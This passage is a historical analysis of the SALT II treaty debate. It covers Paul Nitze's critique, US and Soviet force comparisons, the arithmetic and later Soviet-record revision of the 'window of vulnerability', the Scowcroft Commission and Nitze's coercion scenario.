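In his Chicago speech Nitze also attacked the equal ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The United States had 550, all of them Minuteman IIIs, and did not expect to deploy the MX before 1985, so it could not fill the other 270 places while the treaty lasted. The Soviet Union could fill all 820, so in Nitze's view the real terms were 820 to 550.

This was a forecast, since the numbers on the day of signature were 608 and 550. It was a reasonable one, and the gap in warheads would have been much wider than the one Nitze cited. In the example above, the Soviet force would have had 6,152 warheads against 1,650 on the Minuteman IIIs, a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

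But the treaty did not cause the American shortfall in ICBM warheads. It permitted the MX with ten warheads, as many as an SS-18, and 270 of them would have carried 2,700. The United States could not have the MX ready in time because of its own development schedule, and Harold Brown had already closed the Minuteman III production line in 1977. Rowny himself gave the small number of warheads on American ICBMs as one of the main reasons for the Soviet lead. The rule on heavy missiles was different, because the United States could not have got round it by spending more.

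A country could also use the places it left empty for other weapons, because the ceilings were nested. With 820 MIRVed ICBMs, it could have only 380 MIRVed missiles on submarines before it reached the limit of 1,200. With 550, it could have 650. The same rule applied to bombers with long-range cruise missiles. With the 1,046 MIRVed missiles it declared in 1979, the United States could have had 274 such bombers, although new Trident submarines would have lowered that number. John Lehman, a former deputy director of the arms control agency, wanted about 250 and complained that the treaty allowed only 120, which was true only if the United States also had 1,200 MIRVed missiles.

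Nitze could fairly have replied that slow bombers and inaccurate submarine missiles were poor substitutes. His ratio of 820 to 550 was a good measure of the weapons best suited to a sudden attack on silos, but a poor measure of the overall strategic balance.

### How the leader changed with the measure

The same disagreement ran through the Senate hearings, where both sides had many statistics to draw on. On 23 July 1979, critics on the Armed Services Committee pressed Brown on the treaty's "imbalances and omissions", and he answered with analyses and statistics (Kaiser, 1979, *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*).

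The table compares the two forces in mid-1979, using the launcher and bomber figures that each government declared. Rowny is the source for throw-weight and Warnke for the American lead in total warheads. The ICBM warhead figures are calculated from the declared launchers and the treaty's limits for each type, so the Soviet figure is an upper bound.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
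|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of ICBMs and submarine missiles | 1,710 | 2,348 | Soviet Union |
| Launchers of modern heavy ICBMs | 0 | about 308 | Soviet Union |
| ICBM throw-weight (United States = 1) | 1 | about 3.5 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads on ICBMs | about 2,150 | at most 5,670 | Soviet Union |
| Launchers of MIRVed submarine missiles | 496 | 144 | United States |
| Total warheads | about 4,975 more | – | United States |
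| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | United States |

The Soviet Union led on every measure limited to ICBMs, and the United States led in bombers, MIRVed submarine missiles and total warheads. Both sets of figures were accurate, but the critics were thinking about a sudden attack on missile silos and the administration about retaliation. Missile throw-weight also excluded what bombers could carry, and the United States had more than three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, although some were in storage.

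Warnke also argued that about 70 per cent of Soviet strategic power was in fixed silos, so better American accuracy would endanger a larger share of the Soviet force than better Soviet accuracy would endanger of the American force. The United States was already fitting the Minuteman with the Mark 12A, a more accurate warhead with twice the explosive power. He accused the critics of contradicting themselves, because they called ICBM warheads the only really good ones and then complained that ICBMs were too vulnerable.

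The reply about accuracy was sound, but the charge of contradiction was not. A missile can be both accurate and easy to destroy, and Nitze worried about that combination because it gives each side a reason to fire first in a crisis.

Nitze was also more interested in trends than in the balance of 1979. He projected that between the start of 1978 and the end of 1985, the number of Soviet warheads would double and the number of American warheads would grow by half. The Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets would increase tenfold and the American ability fourfold. If Warnke's count was right, the United States would still have had more warheads in total at the end of 1985. Nitze's case therefore depended on the tenfold increase, which was the hardest of these figures to establish.

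### What the Soviets might have built without a treaty

The administration's most practical argument was that the likely alternative to the treaty was no agreement at all, while its opponents were comparing it with an ideal one. George Seignious, who had succeeded Warnke at the arms control agency, estimated that without limits the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 MIRVed ICBMs by 1985 instead of 820. Vance told the Senate that the Soviet Union could have 3,000 launchers and bombers, 750 more than the treaty allowed, and several thousand more individual weapons.

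Lehman thought these projections alarmist. He argued that the Soviet Union was already spending about as much as it could on strategic weapons, and he expected it to stop at no more than 900 MIRVed ICBMs. He thought the main effect of having no treaty would be that the Soviets kept 200 to 300 obsolete missiles they would otherwise have had to dismantle.

At six warheads per missile, the dispute was over whether the treaty would prevent about 1,700 additional ICBM warheads or fewer than 500. Lehman's estimate was plausible, but even on his figures the treaty did the United States no harm here, because it stopped no American ICBM that was ready to deploy. Neither estimate, as stated, covered the possibility that the Soviets would put more than ten warheads on each SS-18. How much the treaty restrained the Soviet force depended heavily on that possibility, and nobody could say how likely it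 was.

### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire bomber raised the same dispute about what to count. Croker (1980) traces its history in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. American intelligence first saw a prototype on the ground at Kazan in July 1970, and early analysis judged its range to be clearly intercontinental. The first model fell short of that. The improved version could fly a little over 2,500 nautical miles and return without refuelling, which made it excellent for attacking ships and targets in Europe. It probably could not make a round trip to the United States, but it could have reached the country one way, and it had a probe for refuelling in the air.

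In 1973, when Nitze was still on the SALT delegation, he tried to have the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber. Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. After the Vladivostok meeting in 1974, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111, a smaller bomber, would count. Henry Jackson's office objected, and Jackson wanted about 50 Backfires included in the Soviet total. Kissinger then let the delegation raise the issue. James Schlesinger doubted that it would succeed but told the chief negotiator, Alexis Johnson, to "try it anyway".

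The American case for counting the Backfire was weak. Intelligence agencies broadly agreed that it had some marginal ability to reach the United States, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed over the details, which convinced Johnson that he could not press the point. Raising refuelling was also awkward, because American bombers relied on it heavily and Washington did not want its own tanker aircraft brought into the talks. Johnson also thought the Soviets would never agree to count the Backfire, because under a fixed ceiling they would have had to give up another weapon for each one.

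Carter settled for Brezhnev's written assurances, which also covered in-flight refuelling. Edward Luttwak, a defence analyst who opposed the treaty, objected that the Soviets would meet the new ceiling by scrapping primitive missiles and decrepit bombers from the 1950s, and would replace the bombers with new Backfires that the treaty had "artificially" excluded.

Luttwak was right that excluding the Backfire was a political compromise, but the exclusion had little military importance. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired. Adding all of them to its heavy bombers would have given it 351 bombers, well short of the American 573. Backfires would also have arrived hours after any missile attack, so they added little to the threat against silos. Croker, an air force colonel, concluded that the Backfire was not one of the major issues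 in SALT II, but he counted it among the treaty opponents' most popular points of attack, probably because it is easier to explain than throw-weight.

### Whether a better bargain was available

In March 1977 Carter sent Vance to Moscow with a proposal to cut the heavy missiles from about 308 to 150 and limit each side to 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number of Minuteman IIIs. The cuts and limits would have answered much of Nitze's later complaint. Vance also brought a more modest alternative, which kept to the Vladivostok framework and left the Backfire and cruise missiles for later talks. The Soviets rejected both as inconsistent with their understanding of Vladivostok, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

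Officials cited this history when senators asked why the treaty did not do more. *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*, a newspaper report of July 1979, recorded them saying repeatedly that the Russians had refused deeper cuts and that limits had to come step by step. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow and no admirer of the Soviet government, told senators that reopening the terms would at best endanger points already settled in America's favour, and that at worst the Soviets would refuse to discuss changes at all (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The SALT II Treaty*, 1979).

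The Soviets' refusal in 1977 does not prove that they would have refused every offer. The March proposal would have required them to destroy half of their best missiles, while the United States gave up much less. Warnke's remark about cruise missiles suggests that a trade might have been possible, but the administration wanted to keep those missiles. It also cancelled the B-1 bomber that June without getting anything in return. *The Nitze Scenario* suggests that Carter might have done better to hold such decisions back as bargaining chips. That is possible, but there is no evidence that the Soviets would have given up SS-18s in exchange for the B-1.

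Rowny feared that accepting all the heavy missiles in 1979 would set a precedent from which the United States could not recover. He compared the treaty to trying to cross a chasm in two steps. His fear proved too pessimistic. START allowed the Soviet Union 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 warheads, almost exactly what Carter had proposed in 1977. It also limited the total throw-weight of each side's ICBMs and submarine missiles to 3,600 tonnes, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. SALT II had no such limit. The two sides completed the START reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

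START II, a later treaty, would have gone as far as Stone had wanted by banning all land-based missiles with more than one warhead (*Senate Executive Report 104-10*), but it never took effect.

Opponents of SALT II can claim some credit for START, because it followed the American build-up they had called for. But it also followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, and the Soviet Union signed it only in July 1991, nine years after Ronald Reagan opened the negotiations. For about half of the 1980s, both governments said they would observe SALT II's limits even though the Senate never approved it. The later cuts show that a Soviet government could give up half its heavy missiles, but they are poor evidence that Brezhnev would have done so in 1979.

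In a March 1977 letter to Carter, Nitze wrote that radical reductions towards equal throw-weight were not negotiable then or in the foreseeable future, and that the United States would first have to build up its own forces. By his reasoning, the alternative to SALT II was several years of American rearmament in the hope of a better treaty afterwards.

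## How the window of vulnerability was calculated, and what Soviet records showed

Nitze's case for rearmament rested on his Chicago forecast that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of American ICBMs. The "window of vulnerability" was the period in the 1980s when the Soviet Union would have this ability and the United States would not yet have deployed a remedy. The forecast came from a short calculation that depended most on the accuracy of Soviet warheads. American intelligence could only estimate that accuracy in 1979, but Soviet documents have since provided much better evidence of it.

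### The arithmetic of an attack on a silo

A silo protects its missile against overpressure, the extra air pressure in an explosion's shock wave. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives the usual estimate that Minuteman silos could withstand up to 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). A half-megaton warhead, the size carried by the most accurate Soviet MIRVed missiles, creates that pressure out to about 300 metres, which is its lethal radius against such a silo.

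The chance that one warhead destroys the silo depends on the lethal radius and the CEP:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its CEP, it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo, because half of the warheads land within the CEP. The lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of the explosive power, so an attacker gains as much by halving the CEP as by making the warhead eight times as powerful. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) gives a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) less than a 50 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo, and almost a 90 per cent chance with a CEP of 600 feet.

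Bunn and Tsipis used a CEP of 250 metres, the American estimate for the improved SS-19. The lethal radius is then 1.2 times the CEP, and the formula, which squares that ratio to get 1.44, gives a kill probability of 63 per cent. If the attacker sends two warheads and both work, the silo has a 37 per cent chance of surviving each one and a 14 per cent chance of surviving both, so the attack has an 86 per cent chance of destroying it.

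Some missiles fail, however, and Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 per cent was a plausible reliability for Soviet ICBMs. At that rate, each warhead's chance of destroying the silo falls from 63 to 47 per cent, and a pair's chance falls to 72 per cent, which is within the 70 to 75 per cent range that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing in 1983.

The table repeats the calculation using the CEPs that American intelligence assumed and those in the Soviet records, keeping the lethal radius at 300 metres.

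| CEP | Basis | One warhead that works | Two warheads that both work | Two warheads, each 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | American estimate, best case for the attacker | 72% | 92% | 79% |
| 250 m | Bunn and Tsipis | 63% | 86% | 72% |
| 280 m | American estimate, worst case for the attacker | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| 350 m | Soviet records, best case | 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 400 m | Soviet test series for the improved SS-17 | 32% | 54% | 43% |
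| 430 m | Soviet records, worst case | 29% | 49% | 38% |

According to the last column, about 290 missiles would survive an attack on all 1,054 American silos if the CEP was 250 metres, and about 600 if it was 400 metres.

### How the American estimate reached 220 metres

According to Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, American intelligence agencies agreed in 1974 that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP no better than about 470 metres (*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, 2008). They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 metres. On these figures the Soviet Union would probably not have a significant ability to destroy silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

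In 1976 the outside panel on missile accuracy, part of the same exercise as Richard Pipes's Team B, attacked the agencies' estimate. The agencies resisted at first but later assumed a CEP of about 400 metres. Podvig thinks this revision alone made little difference. With the half-megaton warhead of the example and 75 per cent reliability, it raises expected silo losses from about 34 to 43 per cent.

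A much bigger change followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began flight-testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently mistook these for the new generation of missiles they had expected several years later, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. The Team B exercise pushed the official estimates in the wrong direction, but the agencies' own reading of the 1977 tests did more to create the window of vulnerability.

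The alarming forecasts followed from these figures. Podvig quotes Warner Schilling, who wrote in 1981 that people in the late 1970s often assumed the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. If those 210 were SS-18s, they would carry about two warheads for each American silo. But the table shows that two warheads per silo would destroy 90 per cent of the silos only if the CEP were close to 220 metres and the missiles almost never failed.

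Official estimates of the current threat were slightly more cautious, but the projections were no less pessimistic. According to the National Intelligence Estimate for 1981, the Soviet Union could potentially destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos at that time and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. The 1978 estimate had gone further, projecting that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. For that to happen, each warhead would need an 87 per cent chance of arriving, exploding and destroying its target. The Congressional Budget Office reported that engineers found it very difficult to raise missile reliability alone above 80 per cent. The projection therefore looks implausible, unless the Soviets could have replaced failed missiles during the attack.

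Nitze's 90 per cent was close to what the government's own analysts were forecasting. Carter's officials also took the threat seriously. According to a Senate hearing on the fiscal 1981 budget, the president had ordered full-scale development of the MX missile because American ICBMs were becoming more vulnerable.

### What senators could have known in 1979

Senators had no Soviet test records in 1979, but they could have known that the 90 per cent figure described an attack in which almost everything went right. The Congressional Budget Office had explained this in a January 1978 paper for the Senate Budget Committee, which modelled an attack by 264 SS-18s on all 1,054 silos, with two warheads aimed at each silo. The attack would destroy about 40 per cent of the ICBMs if the Soviet CEP was 1,500 feet (about 460 metres), and about 55 per cent if it was 1,200 feet. The loss rose above 90 per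 cent only at 600 feet (about 180 metres), which the office thought a later generation of Soviet missiles might achieve in the mid-to-late 1980s.

The paper also gave ranges for these results, but the public debate usually left the ranges out. At 1,200 feet, there was a 5 per cent chance that 60 per cent of the American missiles would survive instead of 45 per cent. Even at 600 feet, there was a 5 per cent chance that 250 missiles would survive instead of fewer than 100.

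Soviet records show that these forecasts of accuracy were very good. But the office had taken them from a consensus of unclassified sources, and the secret estimates soon credited the Soviet Union with much better missiles. A senator who had seen the newer figures in 1979 had no obvious reason to prefer the older ones, though he could reasonably have asked how certain anyone could be about the outcome of an attack that no country had ever tried.

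One source of doubt was fratricide, in which one attacking warhead destroys or deflects another. If two warheads reach a silo together, radiation from the first explosion can disable the second. If the second arrives some seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a warhead re-enters the atmosphere so fast that a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it, and that such particles could take up to 20 minutes to fall to the ground. An attacker could wait for the air to clear, but the United States might launch its surviving missiles in the meantime. The dust would do much less damage to a rising missile, which moves more slowly than a re-entering warhead.

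Bunn and Tsipis published four years after the Senate hearings, but the Congressional Budget Office had already described fratricide and most of the other uncertainties they listed. They worked out what each would do to the expected loss of 72 per cent:

| Change from the basic attack | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Silos 20 per cent harder than expected | 68% |
| Missiles 10 per cent less reliable | 67% |
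| CEP 10 per cent larger | 66% |
| Explosive power 25 per cent lower | 66% |
| Modest fratricide | 65% |
| Modest fratricide, and some missiles escape between the two waves | 56% |
| All the variations in performance plus fratricide, but no missiles escape | 45% |

They still assumed a CEP of 250 metres, so their doubts did not depend on later discoveries about Soviet accuracy. They concluded that a Soviet planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the silos. In their worst case, aiming a third warhead at each silo would raise the share destroyed only from 45 to 57 per cent, and the attacker would use another 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

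They also pointed out that the formula ignores systematic error. It assumes that warheads scatter evenly around the target, but a mistake in the map of a missile field, or in the model of the earth's gravity over the Arctic, would push many warheads off in the same direction. Firing more missiles would not average out such a mistake. An error of less than about 100 metres would hardly matter, but Soviet planners could not rule out a larger one. They had never fired a missile at Montana, and no country had exposed a real silo to a nuclear explosion.

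American planners were right to prepare for the worst, because a country that underestimates an attacker may lose its missiles. But a Soviet planner would also have had to prepare for the worst, which for him meant Soviet missiles that performed badly. The 90 per cent figure was a reasonable warning to the Pentagon about what might happen, but the fear of a first strike depended on what a Soviet leader could count on, and the figure was a poor guide to that.

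American forecasts of Soviet forces had made large errors in both directions, which was another reason to put wide margins on the 1979 estimate of missile accuracy. Before the treaty was signed, a former science adviser to President Eisenhower reviewed the record of these forecasts in The New York Review of Books. He recalled that a White House panel including Nitze had predicted as many as 150 Soviet ICBMs by 1959, but that at the end of 1960 there were at most half a dozen, barely usable. In 1969 officials had also insisted that the SS-9, the predecessor of the SS-18, carried MIRVs, although its three warheads could not be aimed separately. He conceded, however, that intelligence had underestimated Soviet silo construction for several years in the late 1960s.

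### The MX and the closing of the window

The Pentagon had worried about its land-based missiles long before SALT II. It began a large study of future missiles in late 1966, partly because Soviet ICBMs were becoming more numerous and accurate, according to *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019). That study inspired both the MX and the Trident submarine missile.

The idea of a window gave this old worry dates. The window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union was expected to have enough accurate missiles to threaten American silos, and close in the mid-to-late 1980s, when the United States planned to have new missiles. An early-1980s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted that the silos would be theoretically vulnerable through most of the decade. The first ten MX missiles were due in July 1986.

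The MX would have ten accurate warheads and could threaten Soviet silos, but putting it in existing silos would not close the window of vulnerability. It would be as easy to hit as a Minuteman, and an attacker would gain more by hitting it, so the Air Force had to base it somewhere else. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office wrote that the missile could either move at random along covered trenches ten to twelve miles long or move among several shelters. The office estimated that buying 300 missiles and building 3,600 miles of trench for them would cost about $23 billion in 1978 dollars. The Carter administration chose horizontal shelters, and by the 1981 budget hearing the projected cost of the basing alone had reached as much as $20 billion.

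The shelters were meant to make an attack take many more warheads than an attack on silos, because the attacker would not know which shelter held each missile and would have to hit them all. Suppose that 200 missiles had 20 shelters each, or 4,000 in all. Two warheads for every shelter would take 8,000, more than the 6,152 that a full Soviet allowance of SS-18s and SS-19s would have carried under SALT II. Even with one warhead per shelter, the attacker would use about two-thirds of that force to destroy at most 200 missiles.

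The shelter plan would have worked much better with the treaty than without it. If the Soviet Union could put many more warheads on each missile, it could match new shelters with new warheads, perhaps for less than the shelters cost. The official commission that reviewed the MX in 1983 warned that the shelters could run into difficulty if the Soviets abandoned SALT II's limits on launchers and on warheads per missile. Opponents of the treaty who counted on the MX to close the window of vulnerability therefore had a strong reason to want at least those limits.

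### What the Kataev papers showed

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. His papers, now at the Hoover Institution, include notes he took at the time and copies of official documents. Podvig used them to compare American estimates with Soviet figures for accuracy, explosive power and silo strength.

American intelligence overrated Soviet accuracy from the start. Even before the Team B exercise, the agencies put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at 470 metres, when it was actually 650 to 700. The improved missiles that caused the alarm after 1977 were much more accurate, but their CEPs were 350 to 430 metres, not the 220 to 280 that the Americans estimated. In one series of test flights, the improved SS-17 showed a CEP of about 400 metres.

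The Soviet Union eventually built missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, the SS-24 and a new version of the SS-18, but it did not decide to develop them until 1983 and began deploying them only in 1988. Podvig calculated, for each year, the losses that the actual Soviet force could have inflicted with two warheads per silo. He found that in 1991 the force could barely inflict the losses that American intelligence had said it could inflict about a decade earlier.

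When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, the Soviet Union also did not have quite enough improved missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. Two of Podvig's tables give different numbers for that year, but by either count these missiles carried fewer than 2,000 warheads. By 1983 they carried 4,760, with ten on each of 278 improved SS-18s and six on each of 330 improved SS-19s. From then on, accuracy was the main limit on what an attack could achieve.

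American intelligence agencies later corrected part of the mistake. Podvig cites a history of the estimates by John Prados, which reports that in 1985 the agencies raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390. In the worked example, that change alone lowers the expected loss from 79 to 44 per cent. The correction came six years after the Senate hearings, in the last year of the treaty's planned life.

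The papers also show that Soviet silos were weaker than the Americans had estimated, which mattered for Nitze's comparison of the forces left after an exchange. American estimates put the silos' strength at 5,000 psi and sometimes at 15,000 or more. In 1979 only 334 of 1,398 silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. American intelligence had estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, but Podvig puts the number at about 300. Nitze's comparison therefore exaggerated both the American losses and the number of Soviet missiles that would remain.

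One detail in the papers supports the treaty. Before SALT II capped the number of warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union considered versions of the improved SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the improved SS-19 with as many as 18. Paul Warnke's figure of 30 to 40 for the SS-18 therefore had some basis, and missiles with that many warheads could have overwhelmed the MX shelters in the example above. Podvig counts the cap as a success for arms control, but adds that the Soviets may have dropped the idea because missiles with so many warheads were impractical.

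### How much the Soviet figures settle

The Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, but Soviet and American ICBM bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart. Podvig could not correct for the difference because he lacked details of the flights. Accuracy usually falls with distance, so CEPs in a war would probably have been larger than those in his table, which would strengthen his conclusion.

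Podvig's conversion of the Soviet figures is a smaller source of uncertainty. Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error instead of a CEP, so he divided it by 2.3 and rounded the result. This factor is right if the warheads scatter evenly around the target, but it can't correct for a systematic error that the tests did not reveal.

Most of the assumptions in his calculation of losses favoured the attacker. He assumed that a Minuteman silo could withstand 1,500 psi instead of 2,000 and that 85 per cent of Soviet missiles would work, and he left out fratricide. When he put the American estimates of accuracy and explosive power into his formula, he got the same results as the intelligence agencies, so the disagreement was about the data and not the formula.

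But Podvig overstates when he writes that the Soviet force never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. For silos hardened to 1,500 psi, the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead grows to about 330 metres. With his 85 per cent reliability and the improved SS-18's CEP of 370 metres, two warheads per silo would destroy about 59 per cent of the silos. With the harder silos and lower reliability that Bunn and Tsipis assumed, they would destroy 47 per cent.

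When Podvig (2008) announced the study on his website, a reader suggested that a third warhead for each silo would raise the loss from about 60 per cent, the figure from Podvig's model, to nearly 90. The reply on the site was that an extra warhead would not have done so. The formula supports the reply, since on Podvig's assumptions a third warhead would raise the loss to about 74 per cent even with no fratricide.

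The Soviet records thus refute the forecast that nine-tenths of American ICBMs would be at risk in the early or mid-1980s. By about 1983, a Soviet attack that went well might still have destroyed around half of them, or somewhat more, which is close to the Congressional Budget Office's 1978 estimate of 40 to 60 per cent. Nitze was right that American silos were becoming less secure, but he and the intelligence agencies exaggerated the speed and extent of the change.

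### The Scowcroft Commission

At the end of 1982 the United States still had not settled where to put the MX. Ronald Reagan had abandoned the shelters and proposed to pack the missiles into closely spaced silos, so that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. In January 1983 he asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, to review the problem. James Woolsey, who had sided with Nitze at Plains, was a member, and Harold Brown, who had opposed Nitze there, was a senior counsellor.

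The report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) stated that the Soviet Union could by then probably destroy "almost all of the 1,047 U.S. ICBM silos" with only part of its force, though people often remember the commission for dismissing the window of vulnerability as unreal. The commission's estimate was higher than the Joint Chiefs' figure of 70 to 75 per cent, and the Kataev papers show that the commission's estimate was wrong. Podvig describes the commission as having found a disarming attack virtually impossible, which is a fair summary of its view of American forces as a whole, but not of its view of the silos.

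The commission argued that an attacker could not destroy both the bombers on the ground and the ICBMs in their silos. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast would reach American bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the United States would have more than a quarter of an hour after the bomber bases were hit to fire its ICBMs. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that all the warheads arrived together, the bombers on alert would have time to take off after the Soviet ICBMs were launched.

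An attacker could avoid this dilemma by striking only the silos and leaving the bomber bases alone at first. For that case, the commission relied on the other American forces and the many uncertainties a Soviet planner would face. It concluded that the vulnerability of the silos, "viewed in isolation", was not important enough to justify closely spaced silos or missile defences in the near term. Whether losing the silos would have mattered politically is a separate question, but senators could have made the argument about timing in 1979, because it used only flight times and geography.

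The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It also wanted the United States to develop a small missile with one warhead, ready in the early 1990s, and to seek arms control agreements that would move both countries away from large missiles with many warheads. An attacker would gain little by using one or two warheads to destroy a missile that carried only one. Nitze had proposed small missiles for the same reason at Warnke's nomination hearing. The commission thought the abandoned shelters would have protected the MX "reasonably well" but noted that their need for so much land had caused significant local opposition.

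The commission's plan for the MX had an obvious weakness, because the new missiles would sit in silos that it considered vulnerable. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them very large, could destroy 77 of the 100 missiles, and the 770 warheads they carried, even under conditions unfavourable to the attacker. The commission accepted this risk because it thought the MX would show American resolve, threaten some hardened Soviet targets and give the Soviets a reason to negotiate.

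Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April 1983 and announced that the 100 missiles would go into silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Opponents in Congress continued to resist. The original plan called for 200 missiles in a basing system that could survive an attack, but the programme shrank to 50 in existing silos (Zwart 2012).

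## From vulnerable silos to Soviet coercion

A country that had lost most of its land-based missiles could still refuse an attacker's demands if it had submarines and bombers left. Nitze therefore needed an argument about how leaders would behave to show that vulnerable silos could lead to Soviet coercion. He began to make it in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, and Carter's staff took it seriously enough to discuss "Paul Nitze's scenario" among themselves.

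### The steps of the scenario

*The Nitze Scenario* pieces the argument together from his articles and speeches. It has five premises:

1. Soviet missiles destroy most American ICBMs in their silos, along with other military targets, but spare American cities.
2. The surviving American forces can destroy Soviet cities, but they can do little against the missiles that the Soviet Union has kept back.
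3. If the president attacks Soviet cities, those missiles destroy American cities in return.
4. The president foresees this and gives in.
5. Soviet leaders know in advance that a president would give in, so they take more risks in places such as the Middle East and Africa, and never need to launch the attack.

Nitze cared most about Soviet risk-taking, and he had long believed that nuclear weapons shape conflicts even when nobody fires them. In a 1956 passage that opens *How to Think About Nuclear Forces and Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2011), he borrowed a colleague's comparison of the weapons to chess queens, which may never take a piece but whose position can decide which side dares to advance a pawn.

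Nitze did not expect an unprovoked Soviet attack, so critics who found the idea absurd had not answered him. In his 1974 paper *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he wrote that the Soviet Union did not want nuclear war and would not want it even with overwhelming superiority. He thought it would strike first only if it feared it was about to be attacked. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, he told a television audience in 1981 that "preemptive strike" was therefore a better term than "first strike".

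### What each side would have left

Nitze measured the danger by the forces that would remain after the first attack. Analysts called this measure "residual potential", which Podvig defines as the combined throw-weight of the remaining strategic launchers.

In a worked example in the 1974 paper, Nitze assumed that the Soviet Union would need 2,000 pounds of throw-weight to be confident of destroying one silo or other hardened target, and that it would attack 1,200 of them. He also assumed that it would blanket the airspace into which American bombers were escaping and barrage 100 patches of ocean where it had roughly located submarines. These attacks would take about 7 million pounds, and he concluded that the Soviets could hold about half of their throw-weight in reserve. But he expected their total to be anywhere from 10 million to 15 million pounds or more. About half would remain if the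 total were 15 million pounds, but less than a third if it were 10 million. He warned that his assumptions were illustrative and not necessarily close to correct.

Nitze gave percentages in his September 1979 letter to Senator Church. The table applies them to the forces each government declared that June, using the upper bound for Soviet ICBM warheads.

| Force | Nitze's estimate | What would remain |
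|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | 90% lost | about 105 of 1,054 |
| American submarine missiles | 35% lost | about 425 of 656 |
| American bombers | 50% lost | about 285 of 573 |
| Soviet ICBM warheads | 35% used | about 3,700 of 5,670 |
| Soviet submarine missiles | under 20% used | more than 760 of 950 |
| Soviet bombers | none used | 156 |

He added that the United States would lose an even larger share of its tanker aircraft and that the attack would severely weaken its command and communications.

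Soviet test records later showed that 90 per cent was too high for the ICBMs. But about three-quarters of US submarine missiles carried MIRVs, so even on Nitze's figures some 320 of these MIRVed missiles would have survived, with about 3,200 warheads if each carried ten. In April 1976, in the hearing printed as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Nitze put the equivalent megatonnage of each warhead, a measure of the area it can destroy, at less than twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Three thousand of them could have destroyed every large Soviet city many times over. Nitze did not deny this, and told an audience at Yale in September 1978 that the United States would keep a secure force for that purpose.

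He worried that the Soviet Union would have more left. Jan Lodal, who replied to him in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1976, is one of the experts Podvig cites on whether that comparison was relevant. The argument against the comparison is that extra throw-weight helps only if the two countries keep attacking each other's missiles. It adds very little to a threat against cities when a country can already destroy all of them.

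Harold Brown's August 1977 objection about uncertainty applies here too, because each round in a long series of exchanges starts from the uncertain result of the previous one. Even so, American intelligence agencies adopted measures of this kind around 1976 and 1977, and in a February 1978 estimate they called trends in the remaining forces "highly relevant" to deterrence. The government thus also took Nitze's measure seriously, but that did not make it a good guide to how a president would act.

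### Sparing the cities

The scenario depends on the Soviets sparing cities at the start. Nitze told Congress in April 1976 that the Russians were careful students of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a tool of policy. He could therefore imagine them attacking only military targets if they thought war was unavoidable. He quoted a Soviet military journal from November 1975 that rejected the Western idea that nuclear war was no longer an instrument of policy.

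That quotation shows that Soviet writers still connected nuclear war with political aims, but not that they planned to spare cities. In his 1980 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, the political scientist Robert Jervis noted that Soviet writers expected to attack American strategic forces in a war but never spoke of sparing cities, and that they denied that a nuclear war could stay limited. Nitze's allies urged Americans to take Soviet doctrine seriously, but their scenario required Soviet leaders to ignore this part of it.

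Soviet leaders would also have had to trust an American president to stay calm. By Nitze's figures, the attack would use about 2,000 ICBM warheads, and Jervis pointed out that it would kill civilians in unprecedented numbers even if no warhead was aimed at a city. A president might then order an all-out reply, whether or not it made sense.

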